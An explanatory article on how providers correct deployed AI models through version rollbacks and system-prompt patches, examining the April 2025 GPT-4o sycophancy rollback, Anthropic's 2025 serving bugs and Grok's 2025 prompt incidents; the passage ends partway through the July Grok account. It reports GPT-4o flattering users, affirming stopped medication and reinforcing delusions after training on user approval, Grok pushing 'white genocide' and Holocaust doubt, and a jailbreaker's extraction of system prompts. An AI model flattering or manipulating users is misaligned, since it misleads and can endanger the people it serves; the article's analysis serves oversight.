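# Version rollbacks and system-prompt patches as rapid fixes for misbehaving AI models

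## How a provider can change a model that is already in use

Version rollbacks and system-prompt patches are two ways to correct an AI model that starts misbehaving while people are using it. In a rollback, the provider (the company that runs the model) replaces the current version with an earlier one. In a prompt patch, the provider keeps the same model but rewrites the standing instructions that accompany every user's message. Neither requires the provider to shut down the service or train a new model first. OpenAI used both in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree with users at the expense of the truth. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff rewrote the instructions late on a Sunday night and on Monday began a rollback that took around 24 hours.

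Providers update commercial models often, so they usually have an earlier version to go back to. By spring 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in about a year. How fast a correction works depends mostly on which part of the system the provider has to change.

### The path of a message

When someone types a question into a chatbot app, the provider's software puts it into a longer document, called the prompt, before sending it to the model. The prompt begins with the system prompt, text the provider adds to direct the model's behavior, such as its tone or the subjects it should handle with care. If another company has built a product on the model, the prompt also includes that company's instructions, called the developer prompt. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding tool, describes the prompt as a list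 of items, each with a role. In decreasing order of priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier answers).

The harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the model does the reasoning at each step and the harness does everything else, from running commands to managing permissions, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. Some services also have a router, software that selects which of several models answers a message. The selected model then computes its answer from its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

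A provider can intervene at any of these places, but the system prompt is the easiest to change because it is a stored piece of text. A model keeps nothing in its weights from one request to the next, so the harness resends the instructions and the whole conversation history each time. Once the provider saves the new wording, the next prompt contains it, even in a conversation that began under the old wording. But the prompt also contains the model's earlier answers. If the model gave ten flattering answers before the patch, those ten are still in the prompt when it writes the eleventh.

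How quickly a provider can change harness code depends on where it runs. On the provider's own servers, a new release can take effect the same day. On a customer's computer, the customer has to install the release and may have settings that override it. For example, Codex takes its instructions from a file on the user's machine if the user has specified one, so that user doesn't receive improvements to the default instructions. To change a router, the provider only has to write a new rule. Both models are already running, so the provider can divert messages from the faulty model to the second one immediately if the second has spare capacity, though this doesn't fix the first model.

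Changing the weights takes longest. The provider returns to post-training, which follows the first large-scale phase of training and shapes how the model answers. OpenAI says it first tunes the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the balance among them affects how the resulting model behaves. To repair a fault, the provider must therefore find which signal or combination of signals produced it, then train and test the model again.

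A rollback skips all that, since the earlier weights exist and the provider has already run them in public. But the weights of a large model fill the memory of several specialised processors, and a busy service runs many copies. Engineers have to take some copies out of service, load the earlier version, check it and put those copies back into service while the remaining copies handle users' requests.

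### Whom a change reaches

A correction can reach some of a model's users and miss others. Besides the people who use the provider's app, a model may have API customers, whose own programs send it requests over an application programming interface. Some models also have users who have downloaded the weights and run them on their own machines.

| Change | Users of the provider's app | API customers | People running downloaded weights |
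|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt of the app | From the next request | Usually not; they write their own instructions | No |
| Harness code | When the new release is live or installed | Only if they use the same tool | No |
| Router rule | From the next message | Only if they use a routed service | No |
| Weights | As servers switch over | Depends on the version they request | Only if they download new files |

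An API customer who requests a dated, fixed version of a model keeps that version's faults until the provider withdraws it, while a customer who uses a general model name is switched to another version whenever the provider reassigns that name. Faults can also depend on how customers access the model. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints to three changes that had affected its coding tool and two related products but not the API.

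Models vary further when other companies resell them through their clouds. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine providers and seven hosting services disclose about changes after release. They found that Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same model behaves differently in the two places. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Seven of the nine providers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated version the chatbot is using. One person did the study's scoring, and it relied only on public documents and ordinary API access, though customers and regulators have roughly the same sources.

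A provider cannot change or recall weights that people have already downloaded. It can only publish a better file and ask people to use it. For that reason, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers near the frontier withhold the weights at first and publish them only after a closed release has been tested and has run long enough without substantial harm emerging.

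### Why updates and their reversals spread gradually

Providers rarely give a new version to everyone at once. They may begin with an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the provider compares them with users still on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the results are good, the provider can move to a staged rollout, raising the new version's share of traffic step by step while watching for problems.

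A small test often misses rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 10,000, the chance that it never appears in a test of 5,000 conversations is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61 percent. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 30,000 conversations, and even then somebody must recognise the fault when it appears. A test that measures approval is also poorly suited to catching faults that users like. The sycophantic update of April 2025 went out partly because the people who tried it had liked it.

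A rollback is deployed through the same process as any other model change. OpenAI spent a day on one, saying it wanted to maintain stability and avoid introducing new problems. During the switch, both versions are in service, so two people who ask the same question can get the old behaviour and the new.

Getting a fix onto every platform can take much longer than a day. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure intermittently degraded the answers of its Claude models. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* calls this routing "sticky", because after one message went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably did too. This concentrated the trouble in particular conversations. Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September. According to the timeline in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils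 Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*, the correction was not complete on Google's Vertex AI until 16 September and on Amazon's Bedrock until 18 September, two weeks after the fix was made. The delay did little harm on Vertex AI, because the bug had affected fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests there.

### Four times and the exposure time

There are several valid ways to measure how long a fix took, and companies do not all use the same one. Four moments are worth recording in every case: when the fault reached users, when the provider noticed it, when the first mitigation took effect, and when the correction was complete. The exposure time is the interval between the fault reaching users and the first mitigation that worked.

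An invented example shows how exposure time and the time to full correction can differ. A provider starts sending out an update at 09:00 on Monday and finishes at 17:00. The new version gives confident wrong answers about doses of medicine. Complaints accumulate, and the staff recognise the pattern at 20:00 on Tuesday. At 23:00 that night they add a line to the system prompt that stops most of the bad answers, and they complete a rollback at 23:00 on Wednesday. The exposure time is 38 hours, and nobody at the company knew about the problem for the first 35. Full correction took 62 hours. A user who received the update last was exposed for 30 hours. If the added line had made no difference, it would not count as a mitigation, and the exposure would have continued until the rollback reached the users.

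Another of Anthropic's 2025 bugs began on 25 August, when a misconfiguration caused stray Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers, among other errors. Anthropic identified the problem and reversed the change on 2 September, so users of Claude Sonnet 4, the model affected longest, were exposed for eight days. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), covers the bugs together. It records mitigations for every known cause on 12 September and marks the incident resolved on 17 September, a day before the routing correction was complete on Bedrock. A notice of resolution is therefore only approximate evidence for the fourth time.

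Providers often learn of faults from people rather than automatic monitors. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7 percent in other cloud services. Mitigation took about 1.7 times as long on average in generative AI services (Microsoft withheld the hours). Code bugs caused 21.5 percent of severe incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6 percent by fixing code. They used rollback in 15.2 percent, since it is quicker than writing and releasing a repair. Most of these incidents were slow service or failed deployments. Only 14.5 percent involved bad output, so the figures are better evidence of how cloud engineers work under pressure than of misbehaving models,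 although Chen and colleagues note that it was often users who reported bad output.

### Preparing corrections in advance

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early case that developers should have such measures ready before they need them. *Deployment corrections*, their paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, focused on catastrophic risks, such as a model that turns out to help design pathogens. They argued that testing before release will not find every danger, and that a model can become more capable afterwards as people connect it to tools or find better ways to prompt it.

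They sorted the available measures into five kinds:

- restrictions on particular users, such as blocking an account or limiting access to an approved list;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or shortening the text a model can take in;
- restrictions on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, from withdrawing the model from the market to destroying it.

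They built a four-stage process around these, adapted from incident response in cybersecurity. In the first stage, preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action and writes down who may decide. Some responses should be automatic, because a filter that needs a manager's approval would act too late. The second stage is monitoring and analysis, and the third is execution, which O'Brien and colleagues divide into containment and remediation. If someone is using the model to design a pathogen, disabling their account contains the incident, but remediation means removing the model's ability to help with such designs, which may require changes to the model, time and extensive testing. The last stage, recovery and follow-up, covers the decision to restore service and the review of what failed.

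Rollback is mainly a fallback in this scheme. Customers with safety-critical uses would agree in advance to move to a previous model, ordinary software or human operators. The earlier version may have the same defect, so in one of the paper's scenarios the company refuses to restore older models until it has tested them. The paper's table of measures does not include editing a system prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to hesitate to pull or restrict a model, because doing so breaks the products that depend on it, may drive customers to a less careful competitor, and may breach contracts that promise uninterrupted service. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, but neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-source models, for which they thought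 most of the restrictions could not be enforced.

Later work has adopted the proposal but has not settled when a company should act. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restates it as one layer of a wider security scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that lists "rolling back a model to a previous version" among its responses to misuse, and criticises the policy for not making clear what would trigger a pause or withdrawal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still calls for playbooks on when to revoke access or roll back a version, and for exercises to test them before the industry adopts them.

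The tools are less of an obstacle. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing models in use and found the underlying technology in commercial operation for fifteen. That rating assumes the provider is willing to use the technology. Abraham and Bucknall propose a duty to disclose any change to a system prompt, filter or routing policy within a fixed period, which would give outsiders dates to check. A rollback also takes the faulty version out of service, so evidence may be lost. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal, puts preserving evidence ahead of explaining the event.

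Restoring an earlier version is harder for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats rollback as a procedure to rehearse, and one that involves more than restoring the old prompt. The agent's memory may be in a format that the earlier version cannot use, and tool versions, feature switches and routing settings may all have to be restored together. If the agent has written to outside systems, the provider may need separate transactions to undo the effects. Some actions cannot be undone, and the paper recommends identifying them before switching on the new version and controlling them more strictly.

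## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025

OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready to restore when its April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. Users found the problem in conversation and posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising almost anything they typed. VentureBeat (2025) described a Reddit user who jokingly proposed selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

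In more worrying exchanges, the model reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and got them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Several of the people who published such exchanges were testing the model, so the screenshots show that it would respond this way but not how often it did. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), gives a rough sign of scale by quoting the AI researcher Connor Leahy, who said that strangers were sending him at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" per day as usual.

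### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* mentions better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the company gave no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify.

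By 26 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the new version of GPT-4o "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, and promised a fix. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They patched the system prompt late that night and began the rollback on Monday 28 April. Free users had the previous version back overnight, and Altman said that paying users would follow later on Tuesday (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

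OpenAI has published dates but no hours, so the exposure times can only be given as ranges. The table below uses assumed times of 23:00 on Sunday for the prompt patch taking effect, 06:00 on Tuesday for completion of the rollback for free users, and the end of Tuesday for its completion for paying users.

| Day a user received the update | Hours until the prompt patch | Hours until the rollback, free users | Hours until the rollback, paying users |
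|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | 71–95 | 102–126 | 120–144 |
| Friday 25 April | 47–71 | 78–102 | 96–120 |

OpenAI wrote that staff changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it gave no measurement of the effect. If the patch worked, the first users to receive the update had the faulty behaviour for three to four days, and the patch shortened the exposure by about 31 hours for free users and up to 49 hours for paying users. If it did not work, some paying users had the fault for up to six days. In either case, most of the exposure came before anyone decided to act. Staff reached their conclusion on Sunday and changed the prompt that night, so the change took a few hours at most.

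It is less clear how many people the update reached. OpenAI counted about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. Neowin reported that the new version was not yet available to developers through the API, but The Decoder reported that the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, a reassignable model name, still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. If the alias was switched to the update, customers who used it received the sycophantic model without the system-prompt patch and had to wait for the rollback.

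Neither fix changed the answers that people had already received. OpenAI's two accounts of the episode, published on 29 April and 2 May, do not mention contacting affected users or deleting memories that the faulty version had saved. ChatGPT uses saved memories to personalise later conversations, so some memories from the faulty version could still influence the restored one.

### How the training went wrong

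OpenAI calls its routine revisions of GPT-4o "mainline updates." For each one, staff test many small adjustments to post-training separately, combine them into a single model, and evaluate that model for release. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

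One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, sycophantic models exploit quirks in the people who rate them, so their answers look preferable without being any better. OpenAI's primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, and the combined changes weakened that signal's influence.

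An invented example shows how two changes can pass tests separately but fail together. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' approval gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total score, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering answer 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher once *w* is more than one third. A change that raises *w* from zero to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second change with the same effect would look just as safe if tested alone. With both changes, *w* is 0.4 and the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68, so reinforcement learning makes flattering answers more likely.

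OpenAI has not published its actual signals or their weights. It also reported no ablation (retraining the model with one change left out at a time), so it is unclear how much each change contributed. The company said only that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases and that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's explanation of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was much shorter than its account of 2 May. In it, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Critics read the 2 May account as an admission that OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward for the first time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. But the 29 April explanation describes teaching models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback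 as normal practice, so it is doubtful that this was the first time. OpenAI may have added to an existing use of the data.

The critics' main worry was the source of the reward. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, argued that a model trained on maths problems may learn to cheat on them, whereas one trained on users' approval may learn to manipulate users. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI never promised to stop using users' ratings as a reward. It promised instead to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help if users tire of flattery but not if they keep enjoying it. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a public question session that some users had liked the April version's outgoing personality.

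### Why the tests passed the update

Before release, OpenAI tested the new model on fixed sets of questions, without involving users. These offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, and a sycophantic model can harm users who have no bad intentions.

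None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, responded that the company should have an evaluation for every goal in that document.

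The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also supplied the new reward signal. Because training had pushed the model towards answers that earn good ratings, it was likely to do well on the test whether or not its answers had improved. The test could also miss reactions that take time to develop, such as a user growing tired of constant praise.

Before each launch, OpenAI staff spend time talking to the new model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of an impression that nobody could quantify. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

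Mowshowitz argued that these testers should have a veto, at least until someone has worked out what is bothering them. Such a rule would cause false alarms, since a tester may dislike a harmless new style. In this case a delay would have mattered little, because the update fixed nothing urgent and the previous version was working.

Better tests might not have been enough, because a model can flatter in one kind of conversation and not in another. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The answer depends on which kinds of conversation the test covered.

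### The system prompt before and after the patch

OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin gave a different explanation when he announced the prompt patch. He wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message [system prompt] that had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. If he was right, the fault was in a few sentences of the prompt, and rewriting them should have fixed it.

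OpenAI did not publish either prompt. A well-known jailbreaker, Pliny, who specialises in getting models to reveal or ignore their instructions, had extracted both. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared them, and Fortune (2025) reported the same wordings. The main changes were in one passage about how to talk to the user:

| Subject | Wording at launch | Wording after the patch |
|---|---|---|
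| Attitude to the user | Adapt to the user's tone and preference over the conversation | "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user." |
| Style | "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." | Be direct and maintain professionalism |
| Praise | No instruction in this passage | "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" |
| Aim | A natural, authentic conversation that shows real curiosity | "grounded honesty that best represents OpenAI and its values" |

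At launch, the system-prompt passage told the model to follow the user's lead. OpenAI replaced that instruction with one that set the same standard for every user and explicitly named flattery as the fault. Because the edit removed one instruction and added another at the same time, nobody outside the company can tell which change was responsible for any drop in flattery after Sunday night.

Willison at first believed that removing "Try to match the user's vibe" was part of the fix. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. If so, earlier versions of the model had the same phrase without behaving the same way, so it cannot explain the April change by itself. In its 2 May account, OpenAI attributed the fault to training and described the new prompt as a quick mitigation.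 It also replaced the weights, which would have been unnecessary if the patch had fully fixed the fault.

The prompt may still have contributed. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) described the release as involving both new weights and a changed system prompt. A model newly trained to please could respond more strongly than its predecessor to an instruction to match the user's mood. OpenAI's accounts don't rule this out, because they don't discuss any change to the prompt at launch. OpenAI could test it by putting the same questions to the old and new weights, each with the old and new prompts, and counting the flattering answers from each combination, but it has published no such comparison.

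Several people with experience of these systems doubted that a prompt could fix sycophancy. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that sycophancy learned in training is in a model's weights and a company cannot simply switch it off. Jang called system prompts too blunt a tool for subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully. Adler told Fortune that an instruction against sycophancy might only teach a model to hide it. These were informed opinions rather than measurements of GPT-4o, but they fit OpenAI's decision to use the patch for only a day or two.

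### Whether the restored version was free of the fault

OpenAI said it had restored the previous version of GPT-4o, which it called more balanced, but did not give its date. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as the 20 November 2024 version. This seems unlikely, because OpenAI's release notes list later updates on 29 January and 27 March 2025. Restoring the November version would have undone both, including the move of the model's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. The 27 March version is more likely.

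Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the flattery, Live Science reported, so the March version may already have been too flattering. If so, the rollback returned users to a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI's account is consistent with this, since it said that the April update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic" and that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Mowshowitz pointed to accounts in *Rolling Stone* of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and wrote that this pattern was older than the April update.

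Tests from before the update also found sycophancy, though they measured giving way under pressure rather than praise. In early 2025, Fanous and colleagues at Stanford challenged the answers that ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematical and medical questions. They made 24,000 challenges, using 3,000 prompts and eight styles of rebuttal. According to Artificial Ideas' *For chatting with ai*, the models gave way in 58.19 percent of cases, and in 14.66 percent they ended up agreeing with a wrong correction. These rates combine three companies' models, but they suggest that models of GPT-4o's generation deferred to users before anyone complained about the April update.

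The first checks after the rollback were informal. When a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, it first offered to explore the idea in a philosophical or metaphorical sense, then added that no evidence supported the literal claim. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answered "Nah, you're not a god". A single question cannot establish much, but it indicates that the restored version could still offer partial agreement before disagreeing.

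Researchers soon had more systematic tests, though they did not all measure the same thing. The developer Tim Duffy built *Syco-bench*, which has four parts:

- whether the model sides with the user over a friend in an argument;
- whether it changes its position to match the user's;
- whether it rates an idea more highly when the user claims it;
- whether it plays along with delusional statements.

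Duffy ran the tests with and without the system prompt from each provider's website. Scores on the four parts were only weakly related across models, so a model that does well on one may do badly on another. A provider could therefore reduce the open praise seen in screenshots without making the model any less likely to accept a delusion.

Myra Cheng and her co-authors studied a less obvious form of sycophancy. They gave models requests for personal advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and measured how far each model protected the user's self-image. According to VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement*, all of the models were sycophantic, including GPT-4o. The result is evidence about GPT-4o in general and cannot be used to compare the April version with its replacement.

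The most relevant study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), compared ChatGPT-4o with ChatGPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It tested both through the ChatGPT interface, which includes OpenAI's system prompt. ChatGPT-5 flattered less and pushed back more, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. ChatGPT-4o's average was therefore higher, even months after the rollback. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in the meantime, so the study does not directly measure the version OpenAI restored on 29 April.

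The same researchers found that such results can go out of date within two months. In early October, they repeated mid-August API tests from another benchmark, SpiralBench. GPT-4o's results were about the same, but GPT-5's had completely reversed.

Scores that apparently come from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 are consistent with the interface study. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists them on its page *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. GPT-4o, the baseline, scored 14.5 for the prevalence of sycophancy, nearly three times the main GPT-5 model's 5.2. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored 4. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI also named lower emotional reliance as an improvement of GPT-5 over GPT-4o before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

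The evidence suggests that the restored version was less sycophantic than the April version, but does not show that it was free of sycophancy. The size of the difference is unknown because none of these tests compared the two versions on the same questions.

### What OpenAI promised and what it later did

OpenAI's accounts of 29 April and 2 May contain a long list of intended changes. Later documents show some of them in use:

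| Promise | Evidence in later documents |
|---|---|
| Include sycophancy tests in the release process | Scores for GPT-5 against a GPT-4o baseline |
| Improve A/B tests | Sycophancy measured in early A/B tests of GPT-5 |
| Treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch | No launch publicly blocked in the release notes |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test for some updates | Not mentioned in the release notes |
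| Announce even subtle updates | Often done, with at least one late disclosure |
| List known limitations of incremental updates | Done for voice in June 2025, missing from several updates in 2026 |
| Offer a choice of personalities | Different styles and tones available in the settings |

The best evidence of change is in testing. Besides the offline scores, Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists a fall for the main GPT-5 model of 0.69 among free users and 0.75 among paying users, presumably meaning reductions of 69 and 75 percent. These figures also appear to be OpenAI's own. If they are, the company was by then measuring sycophancy in the kind of test that had not revealed it in April. OpenAI has not published enough about the method for outsiders to repeat the measurement.

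OpenAI's record on communicating model changes is mixed. On 12 May 2025, ten days after the longer account, it announced a small change to GPT-4o's system prompt meant to make image generation more reliable. In January 2026 it announced a prompt change that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. But on 10 January it accidentally reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems in its "Extended" setting. OpenAI disclosed this in a release-notes entry dated 4 February, the day it reversed the reduction.

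OpenAI has included the promised lists of limitations with only some updates. A June 2025 upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode came with a limitations section that listed lower audio quality and occasional sounds resembling advertisements or gibberish. Four updates to the Instant models between February and May 2026 changed the style and tone of answers, much as the April 2025 update had, but their release notes describe improvements and have no comparable section.

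OpenAI's most important promise was to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when nobody can measure them exactly and the A/B tests look good. Mowshowitz welcomed this as a kind of veto for the testers and was astonished that it was not already the rule. It is also the hardest promise to check, because release notes cover only the models that a company releases. They would not show whether OpenAI had quietly held back an update because testers disliked it, or had overruled the testers again.

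The closest public case to a blocked launch is a rollback. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The version was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. This time OpenAI did not have to wait for users to post screenshots. The same monitoring probably would not have caught the April fault, since an answer can flatter someone without containing anything that a content filter would flag.

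## Grok's prompt changes and reversals in 2025

Three times in 2025, new or revived system-prompt instructions led Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to give answers that the company had to disown. Each time, xAI removed the instructions. OpenAI, by contrast, had used the system prompt to contain a fault that it said came from training.

People can talk to Grok privately or tag @grok in a post on X, the social network xAI owns, to get a public reply. Many use the public bot to check a claim or settle an argument. It has its own system prompt, and its input includes the thread where someone tagged it. The May and July incidents both involved this bot, so anyone on X could see the faulty answers.

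### February: an instruction to ignore critical sources

In February, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and asked to see its reasoning. The reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to the PolitiFact article *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but on 23 February xAI engineer and co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had made the change to Grok's prompt.

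Babuschkin blamed an "ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet." He said Musk was not involved and that xAI had reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the block as brief, but without a start time, nobody can calculate how long it lasted.

Babuschkin wrote in another post that the employee had pushed the edit without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. He also defended xAI's decision not to hide its prompts, saying that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. That policy helped here, because users found the line. The post has since been deleted, but Willison reproduces it in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

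After the line was removed, Grok's replies to the same questions remained softened or qualified, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Grok also draws on current posts and web pages, so it may instead have been finding different material. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more transparency about controls other than the prompt.

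### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the public bot's prompt to make it give what xAI later called "a specific response on a political topic". The topic was the unfounded claim, which Musk had repeatedly amplified, that white South Africans were facing a genocide.

Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. When users pointed out that an answer was off topic, Grok would apologize and then return to the subject of South Africa. The instruction was still in the prompt after each correction.

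Platformer reported that the replies continued for several hours that Wednesday and that someone deleted many of them. xAI restored the previous version of the prompt, in effect rolling back the text rather than the model's weights. xAI's statement gave a time for the edit but not for the reversal, so the length of exposure is known only as "several hours".

xAI explained the episode late on Thursday 15 May, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. It called the edit an "unauthorized modification", did not name the person responsible, and said that the person had circumvented its existing review process. It then promised three safeguards:

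- publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where people store and share code;
- extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review;
- a team working around the clock to respond to problem answers that automated systems missed.

Grok was still producing problematic answers that Thursday. In one, it wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because numbers could be manipulated for political purposes. The Decoder suggested this was a side effect of the unauthorised edit, which reportedly also told Grok to doubt mainstream narratives. xAI did not say whether the two were connected.

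The authorised prompt may also have contributed. The version that xAI published on 16 May, after undoing the edit, still contained the sentences "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" (quoted in Saeedy, 2025, *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, Wall Street Journal). By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about the Holocaust. It is unclear what, if anything, xAI had changed in the meantime.

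### July: sixteen hours of old instructions

On 17 June, Musk publicly criticised Grok for telling a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. He called the answer a "major fail", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. On 21 June he asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training, and on 4 July he said xAI had improved Grok significantly.

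Two days later, xAI uploaded a completely rewritten prompt to GitHub. In it, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

The next change was not in the published prompt. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the public bot, meaning software that handles a request before it reaches the model. The company described what happened in a statement on 12 July, which *Groks instructies* reproduces. The update unexpectedly brought deprecated code back into use (old code that xAI no longer meant to run), and that code appended eleven old instructions to the bot's prompt. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. xAI ran ablations, in this case on lines of the prompt, and concluded that three were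 responsible:

- a line telling Grok to be blunt, even if that offended "politically correct" people;
- an instruction to pick up a post's tone, context and language and mirror them in the reply;
- an instruction to answer "just like a human" and hold the reader's interest, without going over what the post had already said.

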